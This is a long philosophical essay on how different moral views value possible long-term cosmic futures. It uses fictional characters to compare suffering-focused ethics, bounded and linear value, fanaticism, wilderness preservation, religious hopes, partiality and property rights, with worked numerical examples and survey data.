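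How far Elsa and Vera disagree depends on how many resources it takes to prevent suffering. Suppose 2% of experience in a galaxy will be suffering unless someone takes precautions, and each 1% of resources spent on precautions divides the suffering by ten. Elsa would spend 1% and Vera 3%. Elsa's plan would have a cross-value of 0.82 to Vera, and Vera's would have 0.98 to Elsa. Now suppose each tenfold cut takes 30% of resources. Elsa would spend nothing, because 2% is a small loss to her, while Vera would still spend 30% on one cut. Vera's plan would have a cross-value of 0.73 to Elsa, but Elsa's would have −1.8 to Vera.

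Nils gains nothing by paying for either set of precautions. Some suffering always remains, so he would rather leave the galaxy empty.

### Whether pain costs as much energy as pleasure

Shulman compares hedonium with "dolorium", computing hardware that produces as much pain as possible per unit of energy. If a civilisation devoted even a modest share of a galaxy to either, the pleasure or pain produced would far outweigh everything that ordinary minds felt. He expects a joule to produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium, because both feelings need connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, and those connections should require about the same energy.

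The worst pains people feel are much stronger than the best pleasures, which seems to be a reason to give suffering more weight. But evolution set those limits. A deadly injury prevents an animal from having any more offspring, while a single act of sex adds only a few at most, so natural selection tended to make injury hurt more than sex pleases. Someone building hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would not be limited by what helps an animal reproduce. Shulman suspects that people who had felt both the strongest possible pain and the strongest possible pleasure would give pain less extra weight than people do now.

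The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pain is much easier to produce in a brain than pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage, which is easy to detect at one spot on the body, and that artificial minds needn't work the same way. His answer addresses the argument from animals, but it doesn't show that the maximum pleasure and the maximum pain are equal. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that people may act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs. If so, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and perhaps nothing is as good as the worst pain is bad.

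Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether a joule yields more units of fear or of pride, when nobody has defined a unit of either. One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a mind can detect. But a machine could produce enormous numbers of these without seeming to suffer very badly. Knutsson also notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

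If the question has an answer, it would matter even to people who count a unit of pain and a unit of pleasure equally. Suppose a joule produced ten times as much pain as pleasure. If 5% of a galaxy's energy went to dolorium and the rest to hedonium, Elsa would score the galaxy at 0.95 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.45 rather than 0.90. Measured in energy, her exchange rate would be 10. Better science could change that figure without changing her values. But Vera would keep her extra weight on pain even if she knew exactly how strong every feeling was.

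### Whether suffering deserves extra weight

*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of views that give special importance to preventing suffering. Most people who hold them also value other things. In Vera's version, which Ord calls weak negative utilitarianism, happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, but it takes a lot of happiness to do so.

Ord argues that this version is either incoherent or harmful. If we measure happiness and suffering by how morally good or bad they are, a unit of one must count as much as a unit of the other, so *k* is 1 by definition. The only other common scale he can think of measures how much each affects a person's own welfare. Suppose that, on this scale, everyone on a planet wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Everyone would be better off, but Vera scores the trade at 10 − (100 × 5) = −490 and has to oppose it.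 She would also have to disapprove when a hungry person stays to enjoy the end of a film.

In a short video, Benthamite, an online commentator, proposes another scale. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. "Two units of happiness for one of suffering" would then have a definite meaning. But these units measure how much happiness or suffering a given amount of matter can produce, so the doubts about Shulman's symmetry apply here too. If the miserable brain felt far more intensely than the happy one, even Elsa would want more than one happy brain to make up for it.

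Vera can also reply that what people accept for themselves doesn't settle what someone may impose on others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a person on a beach who crosses hot sand barefoot for a swim and thinks the pain worthwhile. In a second case, you control a supercomputer that could use 10% of its power to create moments of burning feet and 90% to create moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation to connect them. It is much less obvious that you should run it. This reply matters for a galaxy, where those who suffer and those who are happy would mostly be different minds, but it doesn't help Vera on Ord's planet, where the people who suffer also receive the happiness.

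Ord thinks many people who find Vera's view attractive really want to help the worst off. One test is a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor pain and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would choose the second, you care at least partly about people who are badly off, whether or not you can relieve their pain. That concern would still give Vera reason to protect tormented digital workers, but not to worry much about a headache in a wonderful life.

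Surveys give some idea of the rates people accept. The average shares of happy people that Caviola and colleagues' participants required mostly imply a *k* between about 1.6 and 3.2, while the survey about pushing a button to create a world implies about 100. These averages can mislead, because if half of a group answered 50% and the other half 100%, the average of 75% would imply a *k* of 3, a rate nobody in the group believed in. Also, few respondents can have felt anything like torture, and none has felt what hedonium might feel.

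### Suffering that nothing could outweigh

Nils's view is hard to accept when the suffering is slight. Ord imagines a paradise in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. If no happiness can outweigh any pain, it would be right to prevent the prick even if that meant reducing everyone to a life of potatoes and background music. Most people who hold something like Nils's view therefore apply it only to extreme suffering. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce as saying that no amount of happiness can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord claims that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* names Joseph Mendola as holding a similar view.

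In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is being tortured. If you could end the torture at no risk to yourself, it would be hard to think of anything more important to do, and harder still if the person inside were you. Vinding then asks why it should matter who is suffering or how far away they are. This is a strong argument for giving extreme suffering high priority. It does less to settle whether anything could outweigh such suffering, because the passer-by gives up nothing very valuable by helping.

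The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring the worst possible torture for a week, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect experience machine. Someone who refuses the torture seems to think that this much happiness can't make up for it. The Center acknowledges that others would accept, but replies that almost anyone would want to back out halfway through the week, though the same person might be glad of the choice ten years later. Neither moment seems to be a better one from which to judge.

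According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf thinks that pleasure is good but can't cancel out pain, because it is not pain's true opposite.

Ord's main objection to a threshold is that it requires a sudden jump. His argument uses a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. Someone who denies this must say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain makes things infinitely worse, or accept an equally strange jump elsewhere.

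Many people already accept a jump of this kind without noticing, because they think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as torture. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, uses a similar belief to derive a version of Nils's view:

1. Ten billion lives of unbroken agony are worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. So one life of agony is worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first step.
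3. Adding excellent lives makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives come with them.
4. One life of agony is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together. So adding it makes the world worse too, however many excellent lives come with it.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, but asks what people must give up to avoid it. Denying that all populations can be compared barely helps, because the argument then shows that ten billion lives of agony can't be outweighed, and ten billion is tiny compared with one estimate of 10²⁸ future people. Elsa would reject the first step because she adds up welfare, and so already believes that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Leon could reject the third step by holding that the best lives contain something, such as autonomy or meaning, that outranks any number of small discomforts. Each way out has a drawback,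 which is some evidence that Nils's view is less eccentric than it first appears.

### The empty universe

The oldest objection to Nils's view is that it implies he should want everyone dead. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces this objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own theory in 1955, and to R. N. Smart, who published an English version in 1958. Smart was answering Karl Popper, who had written that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. Popper replied that he had meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

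Knutsson answers that ordinary utilitarians face the same problem. Under Elsa's theory, someone who could painlessly kill everyone in a paradise and replace them with slightly happier beings should do it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many of the usual counterexamples apply to both theories, but offers new ones that he thinks affect only negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* claims that these also have counterparts for ordinary utilitarianism, and that the counterparts are worse. Both sides can also hold that killing people is wrong whatever it achieves. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its work should be non-violent and cooperative.

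Knutsson's comparison is a good defence against the charge of fanaticism, but it doesn't make the two ideals any more alike. Elsa's paradise is full of happy beings after the replacement, and she sees no value in an empty universe.

If Nils thinks happiness is good but can't make up for agony, however, he would rank a universe of bliss without any agony highest and an empty one second. He would choose the empty one only because he doesn't trust anyone to keep agony out of the other. If there were 10⁵⁸ digital lives, and each had even a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of being a life of agony, the expected number of such lives would be 100 million.

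Someone who thinks that happiness is only the absence of suffering has no reason to prefer the universe of bliss. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds this view in Buddhism and in Epicurus, and illustrates it with a temple where 1,000 monks sit in flawless contentment. The temple will collapse in ten minutes, and you could press a button to fill it with a gas that gives them extreme euphoria until then. Many people feel that pressing the button would be nice but not important, whereas turning mild pain into agony for 1,000 people would obviously matter. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, rejected Epicurus's claim that painlessness is the highest pleasure as contrary to common experience. You can agree with Sidgwick and still feel no urgency about pressing the button, perhaps because ten minutes of euphoria is a small good.

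Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of Nils's view is that it seems to support extinction, but suggests two ways to reduce this problem. First, people may have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which populations are best. Second, the threshold could be set at suffering so terrible that it may never occur. It would be easier to believe that such suffering will never occur in a small society of humans than in a galaxy of computers, where anyone with enough processing power might be able to create it deliberately.

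## Whether more is always better, and whether to use the stars at all

Some people would be content with a small society even if a society that filled a galaxy contained no suffering. They think a small society could already have most of what makes a future good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *common-sense utopia* is such a future. Its hundred billion people live in our solar system, on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They are wonderfully happy, can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join any of a wide range of cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing, Earth is an unspoiled natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

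Rosa mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose, an outlook Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", so she would see little left to improve. Maria would be glad for the inhabitants, but she would also see that they were using only one of about 10²² reachable stars.

### Linear and bounded value

*Linear value* doubles whenever the resources well used are doubled. Let *x* be the number of stars that each support a common-sense utopia, and suppose for simplicity that no star could support anything better. Maria's value is then

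V(*x*) = *x* ÷ 10²².

Its graph is a straight line from 0 to 1. Common-sense utopia scores 10⁻²², and even a perfect Milky Way scores only one 20-billionth.

*Bounded value* approaches a ceiling however many resources are added. Rosa's value could be

V(*x*) = *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.25).

This curve rises steeply, bends around the first star, and then stays almost flat just below 1. Common-sense utopia scores 0.8, ten such societies score 0.976, and a hundred score 0.998.

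Rosa's curve keeps rising, so if she and Maria could have more stars without giving anything up, they would have the same ideal future. Their cross-values would both be 1, which would hide their disagreement. The disagreement appears when they must risk something to get more stars. If expanding from common-sense utopia to every reachable star carried a risk of extinction, Rosa would accept a risk of up to 20%, because success would raise her score from 0.8 to almost 1. If she already had ten good stars, she would accept at most 2.4%. Maria would accept almost any risk. If Rosa were in charge, she might stop at ten stars out of caution, and Maria would lose nearly all the value she could have had.

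Many people's values seem closer to Rosa's than to Maria's. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants no longer preferred the larger happy civilisation when choosing between one billion people and ten billion.

A ceiling also makes some of the earlier disagreements less damaging. Leon's society gave Elsa only a tenth as much pleasure per unit of energy as her own planet would. If her value levelled off after a few planets' worth of bliss, a whole galaxy run by Leon would still take her close to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that scale can't make up for inefficient use for people with linear value, because they need nearly all the resources to go to the best use. But scale doesn't help anyone when the other plan contains nothing they value, so a galaxy of Priya's minds, which feel no pleasure, would still be worth nothing to Elsa.

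Value could also grow faster than resources, but someone with such values might accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. Or it could grow ever more slowly without a ceiling, as a logarithm does. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider both possibilities less plausible than the alternatives and set them aside.

### What the ceiling applies to

Bounded value seems to make a near-best future easy to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it usually doesn't:

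1. People with linear value need most of the reachable stars to go to almost exactly the best use.
2. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe leads to the same choices as linear value, because humanity can change only a tiny part of the total.
3. A low ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this.
4. If that ceiling applies to goods and bads separately, a minute share of bads is enough to ruin the future.
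5. If people subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling, many futures do count as near-best, but this way of counting has strange results.
6. So few plausible views make a near-best future easy to reach.

The claim about the whole universe depends on the fact that a short enough piece of a smooth curve looks straight. Suppose the universe is its minimum size, 154 times as large as the part we can reach, and each of the other 153 regions already contains as much value as we could create in ours. On Rosa's curve, settling the second half of our stars would then add 99% as much value as settling the first half, so she would want nearly all of them, as Maria does. Tarsney and Thomas found a similar effect with the average view.

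Rosa could reply that humanity is alone, though nobody knows whether it is. A ceiling on the universe's value would then in effect be a ceiling on humanity's, and her curve would bend where she expects. The argument also works only if the curve keeps rising. If value stopped increasing at some level that distant civilisations had already reached, nothing humanity did could make the universe any better.

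Rosa could instead apply the ceiling only to what humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our domain to one bubble rising from the ocean floor, and Rosa would care about what happens inside that bubble, however many others there are. The ceiling must also be low, because a high enough one would make her curve almost straight over all the stars we can reach.

But this can lead her to choose what is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose aliens we will never meet are equally likely to have ten happy stars or none. Rosa can add ten happy stars for certain, or back a project that adds 22 if the aliens have none and nothing if they have ten.

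| | Aliens have ten | Aliens have none | Rosa's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten for certain | 20 in total | 10 in total | 0.98 |
| Back the project | 10 in total | 22 in total | 0.49 |

Both options give a 50% chance of ten happy stars in total. Otherwise, the total is 22 with the project and 20 with the safe option. Anyone who cared only about how good the universe is would therefore back the project, but Rosa turns it down. Decision theorists call this a violation of *stochastic dominance*. She could reply that she never set out to rank universes and just wants her own civilisation to do well, which is a coherent aim but no longer an impartial one.

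### Counting goods and bads separately or jointly

Rosa's formula covers only good things. To include bad ones, let *g* be the number of happy stars and *b* the number of miserable ones, each as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. She can apply the ceiling to each quantity and then subtract, which gives V(*g*) − V(*b*). Or she can subtract first and apply the ceiling to the difference, which gives V(*g* − *b*).

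| Future | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| Five happy stars | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten happy stars and one miserable one | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| All 10²² stars happy except one | 0.2 | almost 1 |
| A million happy galaxies, a million miserable ones and one more happy star | almost 0 | 0.8 |

With separate counting, a single miserable star cancels four-fifths of the value of an otherwise perfect universe. Another trillion happy stars can't make up for it, because the value of happy stars has already reached its upper limit. To come close to Rosa's ideal, a civilisation would have to keep bad things below one part in 10²². Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's wealth at $400 trillion, and that proportion of it is about four millionths of a cent.

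The result is even worse if there is no limit to how bad things can get. If each miserable star takes away 0.8, two of them outweigh any amount of happiness. Rosa would then have much the same reason as Nils to keep civilisation small, although she never meant to give suffering extra weight.

She could put a floor under the value of bads, as the formula above does. But in a universe with a thousand miserable stars and no happy ones, the value of bads would already be close to that floor, so she would accept a million more miserable stars in exchange for one happy society of seven million people.

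Joint counting avoids the excessive focus on tiny amounts of misery, but it produces the result in the last row of the table. A million happy galaxies and a million miserable ones cancel out, and one extra happy solar system raises the score from 0 to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping", and find it strange that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. Giving suffering more weight would only move the tipping point. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) tentatively weights bads like suffering four to ten times as heavily as goods like happiness. With a weight of ten, ten million happy galaxies would balance one million miserable ones, and one more happy star would still tip the scale.

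Joint counting can also favour extinction. If the worst possible future scores −10,000 and the best scores 1, a one in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels out the value of the best. Someone might still prefer that humanity survive if they expected aliens to settle our galaxies in our absence and do worse with them than we would.

The case against separate counting is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what Rosa counts as a bad. If every unpleasant moment counts, common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people, already contains a great many bads. If only lives that are bad overall count, a civilisation might prevent nearly all of them by letting people get help whenever they want it. She could also let the value of bads fall more slowly, so that one miserable star subtracted 0.01 instead of 0.8. But then she would have to accept that a society of tormented people is only an eightieth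 as bad as a happy one is good, which few people believe.

How Rosa values Maria's ideal future depends on which counting method she uses. Suppose that one in every 10²² stars goes wrong despite Maria's best efforts. The result is close to ideal for Rosa with joint counting, but it has a cross-value of 0.2 with separate counting, and that value could be negative if bads had no floor.

### Gambles with tiny chances

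The most common objection to linear value is that it favours absurd gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Maria scores the gamble about 10¹⁷ times as high as the guarantee. Rosa scores the gamble at about 0.00001 and the guarantee at 0.8.

Philosophers call a preference for such gambles *fanaticism*. Maria needn't act on her preference if she thinks it's wrong to risk everyone's life. But many people find it hard to believe the gamble is better at all.

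With 10²² stars, Maria will still refuse any chance below about one in 10²², because it is worse than the guarantee. That limit disappears if she thinks infinite value might be possible. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanaticism, combined with some widely accepted assumptions, makes any chance of infinite value better than any finite value for certain. On that view, people should spend all their effort chasing tiny chances of infinite value, which Barrett considers absurd advice.

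Taking the possibility of infinite value seriously might also stop Maria from acting as if value were linear in resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone like her would try the most promising route to infinite value first, then less promising ones, so each extra galaxy would add less to the chance of success. The same could happen if she tried to bargain with civilisations elsewhere in the universe, or with beings who might be simulating ours. They think her ideal would still be very demanding, because people would have to use resources for one of these unusual purposes.

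Defenders of fanaticism reply that the alternatives are worse. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. To see why, suppose that Rosa starts with one happy star for certain and that physical limits don't apply. She can swap it for a 99.9% chance of a thousand happy stars, then for a slightly smaller chance of a million, and so on. Each swap reduces her chance of success by a thousandth and multiplies the prize by a thousand.

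After about 11,500 swaps, her chance of getting anything is below 0.001%. If she accepts every swap, she is *reckless*, because she gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. If she refuses at some point, she is *timid*, because she passes up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. She could also deny that "better than" is transitive and say that each swap is an improvement but the last prospect is worse than the first.

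Because Rosa's value is bounded, she becomes timid almost immediately. She accepts the first swap, which raises her score from 0.8 to 0.999, but refuses the next. By her standard, a million happy stars are hardly better than a thousand, so they don't justify another 0.1% risk. She and Maria would find each other's choices equally strange.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* lists further problems for people who reject fanatical gambles. They must turn down trades that seem attractive, and either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their rankings also depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This is easiest to see when the ceiling applies to the whole universe, because the value of another happy life then depends on how much value the Egyptians contributed. Parfit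 used the Egyptians to make a similar objection to the average view.

People can also avoid fanaticism by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, whatever the shape of their value function. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces this proposal to d'Alembert in 1761 and Buffon in 1777. Maria could adopt it, refuse the 0.001% gamble and still want every star. When the chance of success was reasonable, she and Rosa would still disagree about how much to give up for more stars.

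These replies show that a ceiling has surprising implications of its own, but they don't make Maria's gamble easier to accept. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), he takes the middle position that people who doubt fanaticism should prefer theories that permit either choice over theories that forbid the gamble. If he is right, thinking harder about risk might not lead Maria and Rosa to agree.

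### Leaving the cosmos alone

Tom thinks nobody should settle other stars. Baum and Owe describe a case for leaving the cosmos roughly as it is, based on the value of processes that no technological civilisation has altered. Some environmental philosophers want to protect species on Earth because those species are part of a long evolutionary history. Holmes Rolston and others extend the idea to lifeless worlds, because these also have histories and the processes that shaped them are the creative forces behind everything in the universe, including life. Other writers on the ethics of space, including Milligan and Schwartz, complain of "Earth chauvinism", much as Rolston does.

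Because the cosmos changes constantly, preserving it means letting stars form and planets collide without rapid and radical interference from us, not keeping everything still. The beauty of alien landscapes is a weaker reason to stay away, because a powerful enough civilisation might make them more beautiful.

Baum and Owe doubt the case for preservation. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet could be good, and conclude that turning dead planets into Earths would clearly be good. Their argument shows that most people value a living planet more than a dead one, but it doesn't refute Tom, who would oppose both changes because each replaces something nature made.

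A better test leaves out interference. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never visit or affect. He asks whether we should hope that it is sterile rock or that it has life, perhaps even societies with love, poetry, cruelty and disasters. He suspects most people would hope for the full range of life, though he hasn't surveyed them. Someone could share that hope and still refuse to bring life to a barren planet, because they value leaving places alone more than they value barrenness. But if Tom would be disappointed to learn that the distant planet was alive, he values the rock itself, which few people seem to do.

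Nils would also leave the stars alone, but only to prevent suffering, so if a wild planet turned out to be full of animals in agony, he would want someone to intervene.

Few decisions today depend on this disagreement. Only five probes have left or are leaving the solar system, and nobody can yet settle another star. The closest practical question is what to do with nearby planets. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed "planetary parks", areas that would stay in their original state while people settled the rest of a planet. Tom and Maria could both support a park on Mars, since it would protect what he values and take almost nothing from her.

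### What each settled star costs

The table assumes that every settled star is happy and that Tom's value is the share of reachable stars left wild.

| Stars settled | Maria's score | Rosa's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.976 | 1 − 10⁻²¹ |
| The whole Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Half of all reachable stars | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
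| All reachable stars | 1 | almost 1 | 0 |

Rosa gets nearly everything she wants from ten stars, so she could give up the rest and lose only 0.024. Tom loses the same amount each time someone settles a star, whether it is the first or the billionth, though each star is a minute part of his total. He could therefore compromise easily with Rosa, who needs few stars, but not with Maria, who gains exactly as much from each star as he loses.

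Some preservationists differ from Tom. Someone who wants only good examples of each kind of wild place puts a bounded value on wilderness. If one galaxy in a million were enough for them, Maria could leave those galaxies wild and lose 0.0001% of her ideal. Someone else might value a cosmos that no civilisation has touched, as a climber might value a mountain that nobody has climbed. For this person, settling the first star could destroy most of that value, and even Rosa's ten would be too many. They might find a fully settled galaxy only slightly worse than a galaxy with one small colony.

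Tom and Maria could agree to wait. People can settle a wild galaxy later, but they probably can't restore one they have taken apart. Even a million years' delay would put only a tiny share of the galaxies out of reach. Maria might accept that loss to gain time to find out how best to use the stars, while Tom would want the delay to last forever.

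## Religion, partiality, rights and punishment

Maria, Tom, Rosa and Nils disagree about questions that philosophers have argued over for decades. Most people, if asked what they hope the future will contain, would probably name other things first, perhaps God, their grandchildren, their country, freedom, or wrongdoers getting what they deserve. Pursuing some of these values could use as many galaxies as Maria's happy minds would.

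Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), an analysis of more than 2,700 censuses and surveys, found that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, almost one percentage point less than in 2010. Christians made up 28.8% of the population, Muslims 25.6%, Hindus 14.9%, Buddhists 4.1% and Jews 0.2%. Among adults under 55, about three people left religion for every one who joined, although people without a religion are older on average and have fewer children. Religion Unplugged's *Belief Without Religion* describes a survey of 22 countries in which many unaffiliated adults believed in God, a spiritual realm or life after death.

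Societies also differ over what is wrong. *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries about nine kinds of behaviour. The table gives the range for five of them.

| Behaviour | Lowest share who think it wrong | Highest share who think it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53% (France) | 92% (Indonesia, Turkey) |
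| Homosexuality | 5% (Germany, Sweden) | 96% (Nigeria) |
| Having an abortion | 5% (Sweden) | 93% (Indonesia) |
| Getting a divorce | 4% (Sweden) | 65% (India) |
| Using contraceptives | 1% (Sweden) | 48% (India) |

In World Values Survey data from 76 countries, average values in different countries moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, though the divergence has slowed. They moved apart most on homosexuality, euthanasia and obedience in children. When the survey first covered each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. Most recently, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

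These answers don't show what people would do with a galaxy. For example, someone who thinks gambling is wrong might still think a happy future with casinos is close to ideal.

### Religious hopes

An ideal future must be physically achievable, so it may not include what a believer hopes for most. If only God can raise the dead, people can't bring about the resurrection, however many galaxies they settle. This believer may want only modest things from human civilisation, such as freedom to worship and to bring up children in the faith.

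Several traditions contain hopes that need few resources. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote at the end of his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*, that the sages longed for the messianic age to study in peace, not to rule the world. In the Buddha's first sermon, suffering ends when craving ends. In the Book of Revelation, an angel measures the New Jerusalem at 12,000 stadia (about 2,200 kilometres) in length, width and height. A cube that size would have about half the volume of the Moon, though many Christians read the measurements as symbolic.

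The scope of other religious hopes depends on how many minds exist. The Buddhist monk Shantideva vowed to remain for as long as space and living beings endure, to relieve their misery. Someone who took the same vow would have beings to help in every inhabited galaxy, but no reason to create more who need rescuing. In chapter 51 of the Quran, God says that he created jinn and human beings only to worship him, and at the end of the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers to make disciples of all nations. Neither passage is an instruction to create new believers across the universe. But someone who thinks every mind that praises God is good in itself, and that two are twice as good as one, would want worshippers around every star.

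If Daniel's worshippers were happy, but worship used a tenth of the resources that could have supported happy minds, his ideal future would have a cross-value of 0.9 to Maria. Maria's ideal future would be worth nothing to Daniel if nobody in it prayed.

Clara wants everyone who exists to share her faith. She cares about the proportion of believers, not their number, so one devout town could satisfy her if nobody else existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on most religious views, the world is already a moral catastrophe because most people follow the wrong faith or none. Clara has no reason of her own to settle other galaxies, but she would find it harder than Daniel to share them. Daniel could get half of what he wants from half the galaxies, while a single unbelieving civilisation would disappoint Clara.

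How much religious people would lose in another faith's ideal future depends on what they think of that faith's prayers. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna says that people who worship other gods with faith are really worshipping him, though not in the proper way. A Hindu who took this literally might be fairly content with Daniel's galaxies. In the Ten Commandments, God forbids the worship of other gods, and a believer who thinks false worship is worse than none might prefer that those galaxies were empty.

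Believers also disagree about whether worship has to be free. A designer could efficiently fill a galaxy with prayer by building minds that were unable to doubt. But many Christians think love of God is valuable only if a person could refuse it, and a well-known verse in chapter 2 of the Quran rules out compulsion in religion. If Daniel agreed, he would have to give his worshippers a real choice and accept that some would not worship.

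He might even decide to leave the stars alone. In Psalm 148, the poet calls on the sun, moon and stars to praise God, and in chapter 17 of the Quran, everything in the heavens and the earth glorifies God. Someone who took these passages literally could think that a barren galaxy already praises God, and would then have more in common with Tom than with Daniel.

Better knowledge might settle the factual part of these disputes, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people may accept only reflection that can't lead them away from their present beliefs, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Wealth might also weaken religion, since more developed countries tend to be less religious. However, Pew Research Center found countries with high rates of religious affiliation at every level of development, including Israel and many Muslim-majority countries.

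### Oneself, family and nation

People with partial values give extra weight to particular people because of their own relationship to them. Carlsmith's egoists, Bob and Sally, are an extreme case, since each wants pleasure only for themselves. Most people also care about their family and often their nation.

Reflection might not make people impartial. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after years of ethical thought, they couldn't justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Few people would decide not to buy the present for that reason.

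Many partial desires can be satisfied with very few resources. Parents usually want their children to be safe, healthy and happy, and a nationalist may want only that their people survive, keep their language and govern their homeland. Even a very long life would take relatively little energy. If each person used 10 kilowatts, roughly what an average American uses now, everyone alive today could live for a trillion years on less than three months of the sun's output, assuming they could store it.

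The same wants become enormous if nothing limits them. Someone who values every extra year of life equally would still want more after a trillion years. A parent might want as many descendants as possible, and a nationalist might want their nation to be the largest.

Suppose Felix wants as many happy copies of himself as the stars can support. Maria thinks a happy copy of Felix counts as much as any other happy mind, so his ideal future has a cross-value of nearly 1 to her. Her ideal future contains no copies of him, so it is worth nothing to him. If his brother Hugo wanted copies of Hugo, the brothers would disagree only about whom to copy, but each would get nothing from the other's ideal. If Felix wanted statues of himself instead of happy copies, Maria would get nothing from his ideal either, because statues have no feelings.

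More resources don't make a desire to outrank someone easier to satisfy. Forethought's essay gives the example of wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Two rivals with a thousand galaxies each could compete just as bitterly as two with one planet each, and only one could win. Because each would keep trying to use more than the other, together they could use up everything in reach.

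Nobody knows how common such unlimited wants would be among very rich people. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the general population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up only about 1% of those competing for galaxies. The figure isn't based on data, but it shows how easily people with private ambitions or ideologies could outnumber those with moral ideals like Maria's.

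### How a future came about and who benefits

Irene cares about how people come to own things. She compares two galaxies with equally happy inhabitants. In the first, the settlers agreed on how to divide the stars. In the second, an armed group drove the original settlers out and kept everything for its own descendants. Maria gives the two galaxies the same score because they contain the same welfare. Irene thinks the second is worse, even if the theft happened a million years ago.

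Nozick defended a similar view of ownership in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks readers to start with whatever distribution of wealth they think is fair. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that the new distribution must also be just, because it came about through free choices. Someone who shares his view can't tell whether a future is just without knowing how its distribution of wealth came about.

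How much Irene loses depends on how she counts the theft. If she subtracts a fixed amount, enough happy galaxies will outweigh it. If she gives no weight to anything people gain from stolen stars, the second galaxy is worthless to her no matter how happy its inhabitants are. She might instead think that rights limit what people may do without affecting how good the result is. She would then forbid the theft but could still agree with Maria about which future is best.

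People would also have to decide who initially owns the stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if stars belonged to whoever reached them first, a tiny group willing to grab them could control nearly everything. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would avoid this, but some people would have no use for a galaxy, and others might use theirs to do harm. They expect any method of allocation to look catastrophic from some moral point of view.

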